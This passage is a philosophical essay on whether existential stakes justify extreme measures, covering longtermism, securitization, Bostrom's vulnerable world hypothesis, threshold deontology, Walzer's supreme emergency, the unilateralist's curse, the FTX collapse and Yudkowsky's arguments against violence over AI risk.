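Bostrom's cautious figure for the future: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

If he counts only people alive today, the strike kills about ten thousand times as many people as it saves. If he uses Bostrom's figure, it saves about 120 times as many as it kills. It saves more than it kills once he expects more than 83 trillion future lives. If he adopts Thorstad's assumption that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk in every century, surviving this century is worth only five billion lives, and the strike again saves only a few thousand.

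Part of Torres's attack concerns a vision of the future in which vast numbers of digital minds fill the galaxy. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's ‘Against Longtermism’* objects that this is one brand of technological utopianism and that longtermists need not share it. That is true, but the president's reasoning in Häggström's example doesn't depend on this vision either, because Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people counts only people living on Earth.

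Häggström argues that the president's calculation is wrong even on its own terms. Destroying Germany would upset international politics, and would probably add more than one in a million to the chance of a global nuclear war that ends humanity. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be around 10¹³ lives. A president who calculated carefully would therefore not order the strike, but Häggström doubts that we can trust leaders to see this. The correction is also an odd explanation of why the strike is wrong, since hardly anyone appalled by the killing of 83 million people is thinking mainly of international stability.

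Häggström found hardly any flaw in Bostrom's reasoning and was inclined to accept it in the abstract, but he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating it as a literal guide to policy. He compared it to the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette. By Torres's account, he concluded that there are things nobody may do, however much future value is at stake. Torres has repeatedly used the example against longtermism as a whole, which Häggström resents. In a forum reply, he says Torres gives "the misleading impression that I share his anti-longtermism view", and confirms that he meant the example to show how not to practise longtermism. He was arguing for limits on the means and did not change his estimate of the stakes.

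Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, replies in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that philosophers have long raised this objection against consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts only by their results. Longtermists need not be consequentialists. Someone who believes in moral constraints can care a great deal about future people and still refuse to bomb Germany to prevent human extinction.

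This answers the charge that longtermism as such demands mass murder, but it is less reassuring about consequentialists. With ordinary stakes, a consequentialist could approve of killing 83 million people only to save more than 83 million others, and that choice practically never arises. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a consequentialist could approve of the same killing to reduce the risk of losing them by anything more than about one in 120 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can prove a leader wrong when he claims to have found one.

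### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

Häggström's president decides alone, but governments more often have to persuade somebody first. In the 1990s, scholars working in Copenhagen developed a theory of how governments do this, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They use "securitization" to mean the process by which an issue is accepted as a threat to survival and so moved out of ordinary politics.

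The process begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that a danger threatens the existence of something the audience values, such as a state, a nation or a way of life. The speaker adds that unless people deal with this danger first, nothing else will matter. This is only an attempt until the audience accepts the claim. The audience is the people whose consent or tolerance the speaker needs, who may be a parliament, the generals or the voters. If they accept the claim, measures they would normally have resisted become defensible, such as secrecy, conscription or detention without trial. The process has succeeded once the government could take these measures and people would tolerate them, even if it never does.

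A health minister gives a speech about an engineered virus to persuade parliament to pass a detention bill tonight. In securitization theory, her speech is the attempt to securitize the virus, the members are the audience, and detention without a court order is the exceptional measure. She succeeds if the members pass the bill, even if there is no virus, and fails if they insist on sending the bill to a committee, however deadly the virus is. The theory is about what people accept, and it leaves others to judge whether the danger is real.

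The 2019 declarations of a climate emergency brought no emergency powers, which shows that the language of emergency is not enough by itself to license extreme measures. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought that the success of such a claim depends partly on the speaker's standing and partly on whether the danger resembles things people already fear. They generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, or return them to it, because claiming that survival is at stake cuts short debate about alternatives.

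They also noticed that people respond more readily to threats against their own nation than to threats against mankind. In "Existential Security" (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that dangers such as nuclear war call for treating humanity itself as the thing to protect. He later studied why the great powers so often fail to do so. He largely blamed their rivalry, since a government that fears another state will usually put national survival ahead of human survival.

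In Sears's view, then, claims about humanity's survival often achieve too little. This should reassure people who fear that panic will bring in a world government, but not people who fear individual states, because a government can fail to cooperate against a danger to everyone and still cite that danger as a reason to get ahead of its rivals or attack them.

The risk of securitization does not justify suppressing an honest estimate of danger, because silence can also harm people. Suppose an engineer gives her dam a one in ten chance of bursting but tells no one, for fear that the mayor will use the warning to impose martial law. The families below the dam then lose the chance to move away. The risk does give speakers a reason to say which measures they think would not help, and to keep their evidence of danger separate from anyone's request for new powers. The engineer can warn people about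 the dam without claiming that there is no time for the council to meet.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Critics usually cite Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as an example of where this thinking leads. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not quite a black ball, because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household equipment, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, 8,000 people today would have both the means and the wish to do it.

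Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some will want to cause destruction. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count as devastation, a threshold well short of extinction.

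Bostrom discusses preventive policing for a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Such policing would catch people before they act and almost never fail. He describes one way this might work, a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Officers would watch the recordings with the help of AI and could send drones or police, while other systems monitored the officers. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways a state could use such a system.

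He argued that extreme surveillance and strong global governance would together protect civilisation against a wide range of threats, and that this counts in their favour to the extent that the hypothesis is probable. He called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He did not propose making anyone wear a tag today or conclude that the system would be good on balance, and he warned that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life.

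Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes for the study of existential risk, think even this conditional case is dangerous. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they point out that Bostrom, in his summary of policy implications, says a black ball would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invents the technology. A later article for the general public urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Cremer and Kemp go further than Bostrom did when they call surveillance his "preferred solution", but an aspiring autocrat could quote the summary and leave out the conditions.

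Bostrom was less guarded about military force. In a 2002 paper, he imagined a country developing, outside any treaty, tiny robots that could destroy the biosphere. He argued that other countries must treat the mere decision to go ahead as an act of aggression that would justify violating that country's sovereignty before the robots existed. He meant this as a last resort, for a case in which doing nothing would very probably lead to catastrophe. Under those conditions he endorsed pre-emptive attack, and defenders cannot dismiss the passage as a thought experiment that critics misread.

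Belfield shares Bostrom's concern about existential risk but rejects the mass surveillance that Bostrom discusses. Existential risks so far have come largely from armed forces and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of risks from new biotechnology and AI. If so, watching every citizen would achieve little while severely restricting liberty. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point, observing that the powerful states and technology firms that would run the surveillance are often the ones creating the hazards.

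This defeats the case for universal surveillance as long as mass destruction requires a large organisation, but not in the world Bostrom asked about, where one person can destroy a city. People there would have to live with heavy surveillance, live with the destruction of cities, or prevent the invention. Bostrom thought that giving up technological development was "hardly realistic" and would itself amount to a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that his definition of existential catastrophe creates this dilemma. If humanity lived well for a billion years with roughly its present technology, the definition would count that as a catastrophe, so a general halt can never be the safe option. People who care only about extinction or mass death can consider a ban on a particular technology on its merits.

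### When the response does the damage

*Democratising Risk* is more broadly about response risk. Climate scientists already treat a society's response as a component of risk, alongside the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp mention a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would work only as long as the spraying continued. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long period, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly instead of gradually, on top of the first disaster.

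Cremer and Kemp's political example is the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis by seizing emergency powers. Officials justify this by saying that the public will panic, but research on disasters finds that mass panic is largely a myth and that officials are more likely to panic than the public. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of the disaster. This suggests that the powers do harm, but governments may also use more of them when a rescue is already going badly. Cremer and Kemp add that extreme powers are easier to justify when people are more afraid, and that extinction is the greatest fear of all.

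Balwit replies that longtermists should not take actions that would damage humanity's long-term prospects, so the criticism applies only to people who reason badly from the theory. She is right in terms of expected value, but Cremer and Kemp are worried about people who reason badly or have something to gain. Officials who ask for emergency powers often also estimate how much those powers would help, and they will seldom report that the powers would do more harm than good.

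Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how likely catastrophes are separately from arguments about which futures are worth having. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, borrow methods from disaster research and recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values. Most importantly, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine any proposed policy, and a wider public to approve it before it takes effect. In the 2021 version of their paper, they argue that the subject's high stakes call for more scrutiny.

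Cremer and Kemp expect democracy to work as a fail-safe, because groups whose members think differently tend to make fewer mistakes and voters rarely agree to their own destruction. They find it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

That is plausible when the voters are the ones who would die. In Häggström's story the Americans would vote and the Germans would die, so the fail-safe protects people only if they belong to the public that decides. Future people cannot belong to it, and Belfield complains that present institutions already shift burdens onto them. According to securitization theory, a speaker needs an audience's consent to set normal rules aside, so requiring consent may not prevent extreme measures. The elected United States Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days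 after the attacks of September 2001. An assembly that has months to deliberate and hears from people who propose alternatives is a much better check than a frightened one that votes overnight, though its majority can still decide to sacrifice a minority.

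## The view that high stakes leave moral and legal limits in place

A moral constraint is a rule, such as not killing innocents, that forbids an act even when the act would have better results. Anyone who thinks it wrong for an assembly to sacrifice a minority, even to save more people than it kills, believes in such a constraint. Philosophers call theories that include these constraints deontological.

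A standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and giving them his organs. Nearly everyone condemns this, although it would leave four more people alive. Yet most people would allow a bystander to switch a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it will kill one. One explanation, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, is that the surgeon needs the healthy person's body to save the others, whereas the bystander would save the five even if the second track were empty.

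Absolutists hold that no number of lives at stake justifies breaking a moral constraint. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which is harder to accept when the world might really perish. If police could find a hidden nuclear bomb only by torturing an innocent person, an absolutist would have to let a million people die. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, but the law on torture is absolutist. The United Nations Convention against Torture allows no exception for war or other emergencies. International law is more flexible about rights such as free movement, which governments may suspend when an emergency threatens the life of the nation.

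### How many lives it takes

Many deontologists prefer threshold deontology, the view that moral constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very high level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is a leading defender. According to *Deontology at the Threshold*, by his critic Alexander (2000), Moore thinks it wrong to torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible or even mandatory once the number saved is large enough. Thomas Nagel once suggested that killing an innocent person might become permissible once it would save fifty lives. On some versions, the level rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so saving a few people could justify a lie but not a murder.

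One objection to thresholds is that nothing explains why the level should be fifty and not forty-nine. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, answers a version of this objection from the philosopher Anthony Ellis. Suppose hijackers will blow up a plane with 400 passengers unless we murder someone. A threshold deontologist says that murder is wrong to save one passenger but not to save 400, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Ellis argues that nothing could fix that point, because the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths have no common scale. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, sums up Alexander's similar complaint that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary".

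Alexander also devised cases in which a threshold gives strange results. Suppose that police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages beside bombs set for noon, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. That leaves 99 people in danger, so the police apparently have to stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one person, which the theory was supposed to forbid.

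In another case there are only 99 hostages, so the police may not torture the mother. They lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. With 100 people in danger, they may now torture her, and everyone at risk from the bomb survives, including the man. Under this threshold, the police seem to benefit from endangering one more person.

Cook replies to the first case that the torture is a single continuing act, which the police may finish because it will eventually save all 100. He adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty, the torture would never have been permissible. But then the police could not know whether they were allowed to begin until they had finished. His reply to the second case is better. Luring the man uses him as a means to torturing someone else, which is a further wrong, and 100 lives were only just enough to justify the torture alone.

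Cook proposes a range rather than a single number. Killing one person might be forbidden when it would save fewer than 50, optional between 50 and 100, and required above that. He would set the limits by consulting people's considered moral judgements. But a range has two limits to explain instead of one, and Ellis had already objected that if everyone agreed on 50 without being able to say why, the agreement would be "an utterly bizarre mystery".

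Saving a million people can differ from saving two even if it is hard to say where the line falls, just as a heap of sand differs from a few grains although nobody can say how many grains make a heap. Alexander's cases are more troubling because they show that people could manipulate the number of lives at stake, though only when a single life would determine whether that number reaches the line.

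With extinction, the exact number hardly matters, since eight billion deaths exceed any threshold that philosophers have seriously proposed. What matters is whether a small chance of preventing those deaths counts as well. Suppose the threshold is 100 lives in expectation, and take Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future people:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 100 lives

A constraint against torture would then protect almost no one, because anyone who could lower the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred trillion would be free to torture an innocent person.

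Threshold deontologists can avoid this by requiring near certainty as well as large numbers. Nagel wrote that the case for breaking a constraint must be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Under that condition, the president in Häggström's story may not destroy Germany to stop a one-in-a-million plot, however many future people he counts. But someone with a 10 per cent chance of saving all eight billion people would also have to respect the constraint, while someone certain to save a thousand might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontologists have only recently begun to ask how constraints apply when outcomes are uncertain. For claims about extinction, that question matters far more than whether the threshold is 49 or 50.

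### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, credits Walzer with developing the idea into a full doctrine.

Walzer required the danger to be both imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind. Ordinary defeat is not enough, however close, because nations can survive losing a war. A terrible danger that is still far off leaves time to try something else.

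Walzer's example was the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had few ways to attack Germany except from the air, and crews flying at night could seldom find a target smaller than a city. Churchill declared that year that he was waging "a military and not a civilian war", but within eighteen months British bombers were attacking civilians too. Walzer thought that a Nazi victory was close and would have been an immeasurable evil, and that the bombing could therefore be defended at first.

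By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain no longer faced imminent defeat, but the bombing grew heavier and went on almost to the end. Walzer concluded that Britain killed far more German civilians after the emergency had passed than during it, and that it had no moral reason for the later killing. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that bombing cities would shorten the war and save lives on balance. Walzer rejected this because it used a calculation of lives saved to justify killing civilians when Britain's survival was no longer in doubt.

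Other theorists think Walzer was wrong to allow any exception. Igor Primoratz's *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* contrasts those who treat the protection of civilians as absolute with those who, like Walzer, would override it only in extreme circumstances. Walzer's position is also hard to reconcile with his condemnation of terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, since the British raids of 1940 to 1942 appear to fit that description.

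Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether one's enemies could also use the supreme emergency doctrine. Walzer extended it, with some hesitation, to a single nation that faces extermination or enslavement. Most governments in a desperate war can persuade themselves that they face one of these. In early 1945, with the Soviet army approaching, German leaders could have said that their nation's survival was at stake. Limiting the exception to the side that is in the right helps little when each side believes that it is.

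Human extinction easily passes the test of gravity, so for existential risk most of the argument would be about whether the threat is imminent. Even a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years is not imminent in the way that a German invasion seemed to be in 1940. Passing both tests also would not show that breaking the rule would help. Walzer knew that the bombing was a gamble, in which Britain committed a definite crime without knowing whether it would gain anything.

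### Reasons to distrust one's own reasons

Some people accept firm limits even though they think only consequences matter in the end. Yudkowsky (2008) gives an evolutionary argument for this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues that ancestors who sincerely believed they should seize power for the good of the tribe, and then used it for themselves, left more descendants. People today have therefore inherited minds that produce unselfish reasons for selfish acts, which he compares to running on "corrupted hardware".

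People cannot correct for this bias by checking how convinced they feel, because the bias would make them feel just as convinced. Yudkowsky's remedy is to follow the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe" even when breaking it seems best. If a philosopher asks whether he would kill one person when this was certain to save five, he can answer that no human is entitled to that certainty. He concedes that this answer looks like a dodge. He does not think killing is always wrong, and he would accept such a killing by an artificial mind that judged probabilities well and was not prone to corruption by power. A commenter pointed out that moral philosophers such as R. M. Hare had long discussed similar ideas.

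The usual objection is that a rule of this kind is unstable. When someone can see that breaking the rule would do more good, following it is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls irrational rule-worship, and breaking it shows that she was judging acts by their results all along. Yudkowsky has a fair answer, since he thinks she should doubt her judgement that breaking the rule would do more good. He has more trouble explaining why a murder victim has a personal complaint, and not just grounds for saying that the murderer was careless with evidence.

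His argument applies well to a leader who decides that saving the world requires giving him more power. It applies less well to someone who expects to go to prison for life for breaking the rules, though she may still want fame or revenge.

The unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, needs no selfish motive at all. Suppose that 20 well-meaning people could each take some drastic step alone, that the step would in fact do harm, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody acts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

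1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 20 people can each take a harmful action alone, and each judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance that someone will take it, because one person's mistake is enough. With 100 people, the figure is above 99 per cent. If the 20 acted only when a majority agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in two billion. But people who read the same books and talk to one another make similar mistakes, so the real gain from voting would be much smaller.

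The curse also gives someone who is alone in favouring a step reason to doubt her own judgement. Suppose three equally informed colleagues are each right 95 per cent of the time, whether the step is good or bad, and start out thinking the two equally likely. If one favours the step, the other two oppose it, and their judgements are independent, the odds are 19 to 1 that the one in favour is wrong. She should trust her own judgement more if she has evidence that the others have not seen, but then she can usually show it to them first.

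The same arithmetic applies to governments. If ten countries could each start cooling the planet with reflective particles, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking this wise, the chance that at least one would make that mistake is about 40 per cent.

### Karnofsky's warning and the FTX fraud

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct large donations within the effective altruism movement, warned his colleagues about their central idea, maximising the good. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that anyone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible plan unless that thing is exactly the right one. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good, and they disagree about it. Some think a future with more people is better, and others think nearly the opposite.

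He also worried about honesty. He thought that if 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory favours keeping promises and telling the truth, and 20 per cent concluded that it does not, the community would be unusually dishonest. The minority could do a great deal of damage, and honest people would find it harder to stay honest among liars.

Karnofsky believed that effective altruists had mostly avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people who did not take their ideas to extremes. One commenter replied that the pressures towards moderation, such as wanting to get on with other people and live a normal life, were stronger than the pressures towards extremes. David Manheim (2022) disagreed with Karnofsky in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*. He thought that effective altruism did not require maximising, but that the community had gone too far towards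 it and was already suffering "substantial damage".

Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and in 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding customers of billions of dollars. Those who think this confirms Karnofsky's warning can point to Bankman-Fried's remarks about risk. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing the one we have. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would take it, and he did not back down when Cowen asked about taking it repeatedly. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is about 1 in 840. At the trial his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought the only moral rule that mattered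 was to do whatever would maximise utility.

Others doubt that philosophy had much to do with Bankman-Fried's fraud. Plenty of financiers commit fraud without having read any philosophy, and he denied that he had meant to steal. Anyone who honestly worked out the consequences would have seen that fraud was likely to ruin the causes he supported, so he may have maximised badly. Karnofsky had already answered this defence, arguing that even if true maximising would avoid such mistakes, spreading that goal among ordinary people could still cause them.

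The fraud fits Karnofsky's claim that a few people acting badly can do enormous harm, but one case cannot show that effective altruists cheat more often than other people. Karnofsky said afterwards that he had become more worried and would now write the reassuring part of his essay quite differently.

### Only law

Critics of people who fear AI often say that this fear leads logically to violence, and they said so again in April 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky (2026) replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the danger calls for a particular kind of force, and that private violence would be both useless and frightening.

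He starts from the difference between a law and a threat. In a well-run state, official force is predictable, avoidable, and meant to be avoided. A taxpayer knows that if she pays, nobody will arrest her. The law may be unjust, but the force comes from a few sources whose rules she can learn. If private citizens also used force whenever their beliefs seemed to require it, nobody could learn all the rules, and people would be right to be afraid.

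The law Yudkowsky wants is an international treaty against building more capable AI. It would gather the expensive specialised chips that developers need into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He acknowledges that this involves force but denies that it requires a worldwide tyranny, pointing out that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without one. Some of his readers replied that governments agreed to nuclear controls only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

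He argues that attacks on companies or researchers would fail because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close his laboratory, the company would replace him. If a government ruined one AI firm, others would buy the chips it had been using. If a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a similar one a few months later. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but he thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

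Desperation does not change this. Yudkowsky imagines a parent whose child has cancer, and asks how sure the parent must be of the diagnosis before killing puppies. He answers that certainty is irrelevant, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. He adds that violent movements lose public sympathy and tend to fail, and that opponents who taunt worried people for not being violent expect to gain from any attack.

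He also accuses some critics of the appeal to consequences fallacy. They reason that AI could not exterminate humanity because, if it could, somebody might use that fact to justify violence. As with longtermism, the chance that somebody will misuse a belief does not make it false. Yudkowsky likewise rejects the demand that people stop criticising AI in case a disturbed person acts on what they say, since this would let any such person decide what everyone else may discuss. He accepts that leaders of the movement have a duty to ask their followers not to be violent.

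### If violence worked

Much of the essay depends on the claim that attacks achieve nothing. But showing that an attack would fail to save the world is not enough for someone who reasons by expected value, because even a tiny reduction in the risk would count in its favour. One commenter objected that a few months' delay could give governments time to act or researchers time to make progress. Yudkowsky therefore also needs his claim that violence damages the cause and so makes extinction more likely.

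The evidence partly supports this. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read about protests. Peaceful protest improved their attitude to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest made no reliable difference. A commenter who had reviewed the research gave an 80 per cent probability that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40 per cent that it backfires. Another objected that successful violent groups often hide what they did, and that the American revolutionaries won. Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to states with functioning police.

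In the case of AI, there is a more specific reason to expect an attack to do harm. Yudkowsky thinks the only adequate remedy is a treaty between great powers, which needs the support of millions of voters and of officials who dislike one another. An attack makes everyone who supports the treaty look dangerous to the people whose agreement they need.

If violence did work, some objections would remain. Attackers who had found a noble excuse for killing would still have reason to distrust their own judgement, and the unilateralist's curse would still apply to a movement with thousands of members. When someone asked on social media whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky said that he had not claimed this and linked to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. But that essay's argument also ultimately rests on consequences. Neither essay explains why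 it would be wrong to murder one person if this were certain to save everyone. Many threshold deontologists would permit that murder, although an absolutist would not.

In practice nobody is in that position, but the reason for rejecting violence still matters. A commenter on the 2026 essay observed that people become uneasy when they expect to hear that terrorism is wrong and instead hear a long argument that it would fail. The commenter has a point. A neighbour who doesn't kill you because he has calculated that it wouldn't help is less reassuring than one who would never consider it, since the first might revise his calculation.

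### Is a treaty enforced by air strikes an extreme measure?

In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of his proposed ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Liron Shapira (2026), who supports such a ban, debated the passage with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Shapira argued that every enforceable law includes force as a last resort, and that it is misleading to describe the whole policy as a call for violence. Alioto replied that people work in data centres, and that the passage makes no exception for allies or for countries that never signed up to the ban.

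Shapira is right that proposing a treaty differs from inciting a crime. The strikes would also differ from the British bombing that Walzer discussed, in which crews aimed at cities because they could not hit anything smaller. A missile can destroy a single building after the staff have been warned and had time to leave. A government that did this would not have to target civilians, so it would not need Walzer's exception.

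Alioto's point about countries outside the treaty is harder to answer. A citizen who dislikes a law still lives under the government that made it, but a state that never signed the treaty has not agreed to its terms. The United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. When Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, calling it a threat to Israel's survival, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. Strikes on illegal data centres could be lawful if the Council authorised them. Without that authority, the signatories would be breaking international law to enforce the treaty, even if they had clearly announced their intentions.

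State power does not guarantee predictable rules either. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everyone breaks them, so officials can punish whomever they choose. A treaty would need precise limits on chips, inspectors both sides trust, and a chance to correct mistakes before anyone launched a missile. Otherwise a great power could use the treaty as an excuse to attack a rival.

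The gravest objection is that a strike might start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats warn its government plainly and then destroy the building with conventional weapons if the warning failed. He does not expect North Korea to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that kills ten million people:

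0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths

The strike would save more lives than it took, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone will believe the strike lowers the risk by much more than that, while someone who thinks the data centre is harmless will see 100,000 expected deaths with no benefit. A treaty can settle in advance who decides between these views and what evidence they must have, but the strike would still not be a moderate measure.

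## Whether people reason better when more is at stake

Experiments suggest that people try harder when they have more to gain or lose, but that trying harder seldom makes them much more accurate. For example, a government deciding whether to destroy a foreign data centre would have to estimate how likely the machines inside were to cause a catastrophe, and how likely the strike was to start a war. A mistake in either estimate could kill millions of people, but the officials making the estimates might not think much more clearly than usual.

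### What higher stakes should change

Consider a precaution that costs *C* and removes a danger completely. Without it, there is a probability *p* of losing *L*. The precaution is worth its cost if:

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act. Suppose the council can repair the engineer's dam for $10 million. The threshold then depends on what lies below the dam:

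A warehouse worth $20 million: 10/20 = 50 per cent

A town worth $10 billion, counting the lives of its people: 10/10,000 = 0.1 per cent

In the first case the council should repair the dam only if it will probably burst, but in the second it should pay for repairs even if the chance is only one in five hundred. The dam is no weaker in the second case. A councillor can vote for repairs without believing that the dam will burst. Anyone who infers from her vote that it will burst has confused a low threshold with a high probability. If *L* has no upper limit, the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero, which is how high stakes lead to fanaticism.

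Higher stakes also make it more expensive to be wrong about *p*. If the council's estimate is off by one percentage point, the expected cost of the mistake is at most 1 per cent of *L*, which is $200,000 for the warehouse and $100 million for the town. The actual cost depends on the precaution. With repairs at $10 million, the council doesn't need to know whether the town faces a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of a flood, because it should pay either way. But suppose that repairs are impossible and the only remedy is to move the whole town, for $500 million. The threshold is now 5 per cent:

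If the true chance is 1 per cent, moving costs $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

If the true chance is 10 per cent, staying saves $500 million but means an expected loss of $1 billion.

A council that gets this wrong is worse off by $400 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. So high stakes are a reason to take cheap precautions before anyone knows the probability accurately, and to estimate it carefully before taking expensive ones. Emergency powers and air strikes also call for a careful estimate first, because *C* includes the harm they may do.

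The philosopher Richard Rudner applied similar reasoning to science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered how unlikely an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists would set off the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

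One objection is that scientists can report the probability and let other people decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 per cent, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) agrees with critics that his argument is flawed, but defends a repaired version for scientists who advise governments. An engineer who advises the council has to decide when to stop testing the dam and whether to give a single figure, a range or a plain warning.

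The stakes affect how much evidence people should want before they rely on a claim, but they are not evidence for it, so Rudner's argument doesn't justify believing whatever would be safest to believe. The argument also applies to more than one side of a dispute. A company that says its AI system cannot escape human control needs very strong evidence, because a mistake might be fatal. A minister who says that detention without trial will stop an epidemic also needs strong evidence, because a mistake would put innocent people in prison for nothing.

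### Bob and the bank

Some philosophers go further and hold that the stakes affect what a person knows. In their standard example, Bob is driving home with his wife on a Friday and wants to deposit some money at the bank. The queues are long, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, it does not much matter when they deposit the money. In the other, a large and important cheque they have written will bounce unless the money is in the account before Monday.

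Many philosophers think Bob knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, although he has the same evidence in both. Contextualists explain this by saying "know" has a stricter meaning in some conversations than in others. Others hold that what a person stands to lose helps determine whether he knows. More traditional philosophers reply that the stakes matter only indirectly, perhaps because a worried Bob would be less confident.

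All three explanations assume that ordinary speakers judge the two versions differently. Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019) with 4,504 people at nineteen sites in fifteen countries, each of whom read one version in their own language. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood how important the deposit was, leaving 3,530. Among those who read the low-stakes version, 85 per cent accepted Bob's claim to know, compared with 82 per cent of those who read the high-stakes version. With so many participants, the difference is probably real, but it is far too small to support a theory of knowledge.

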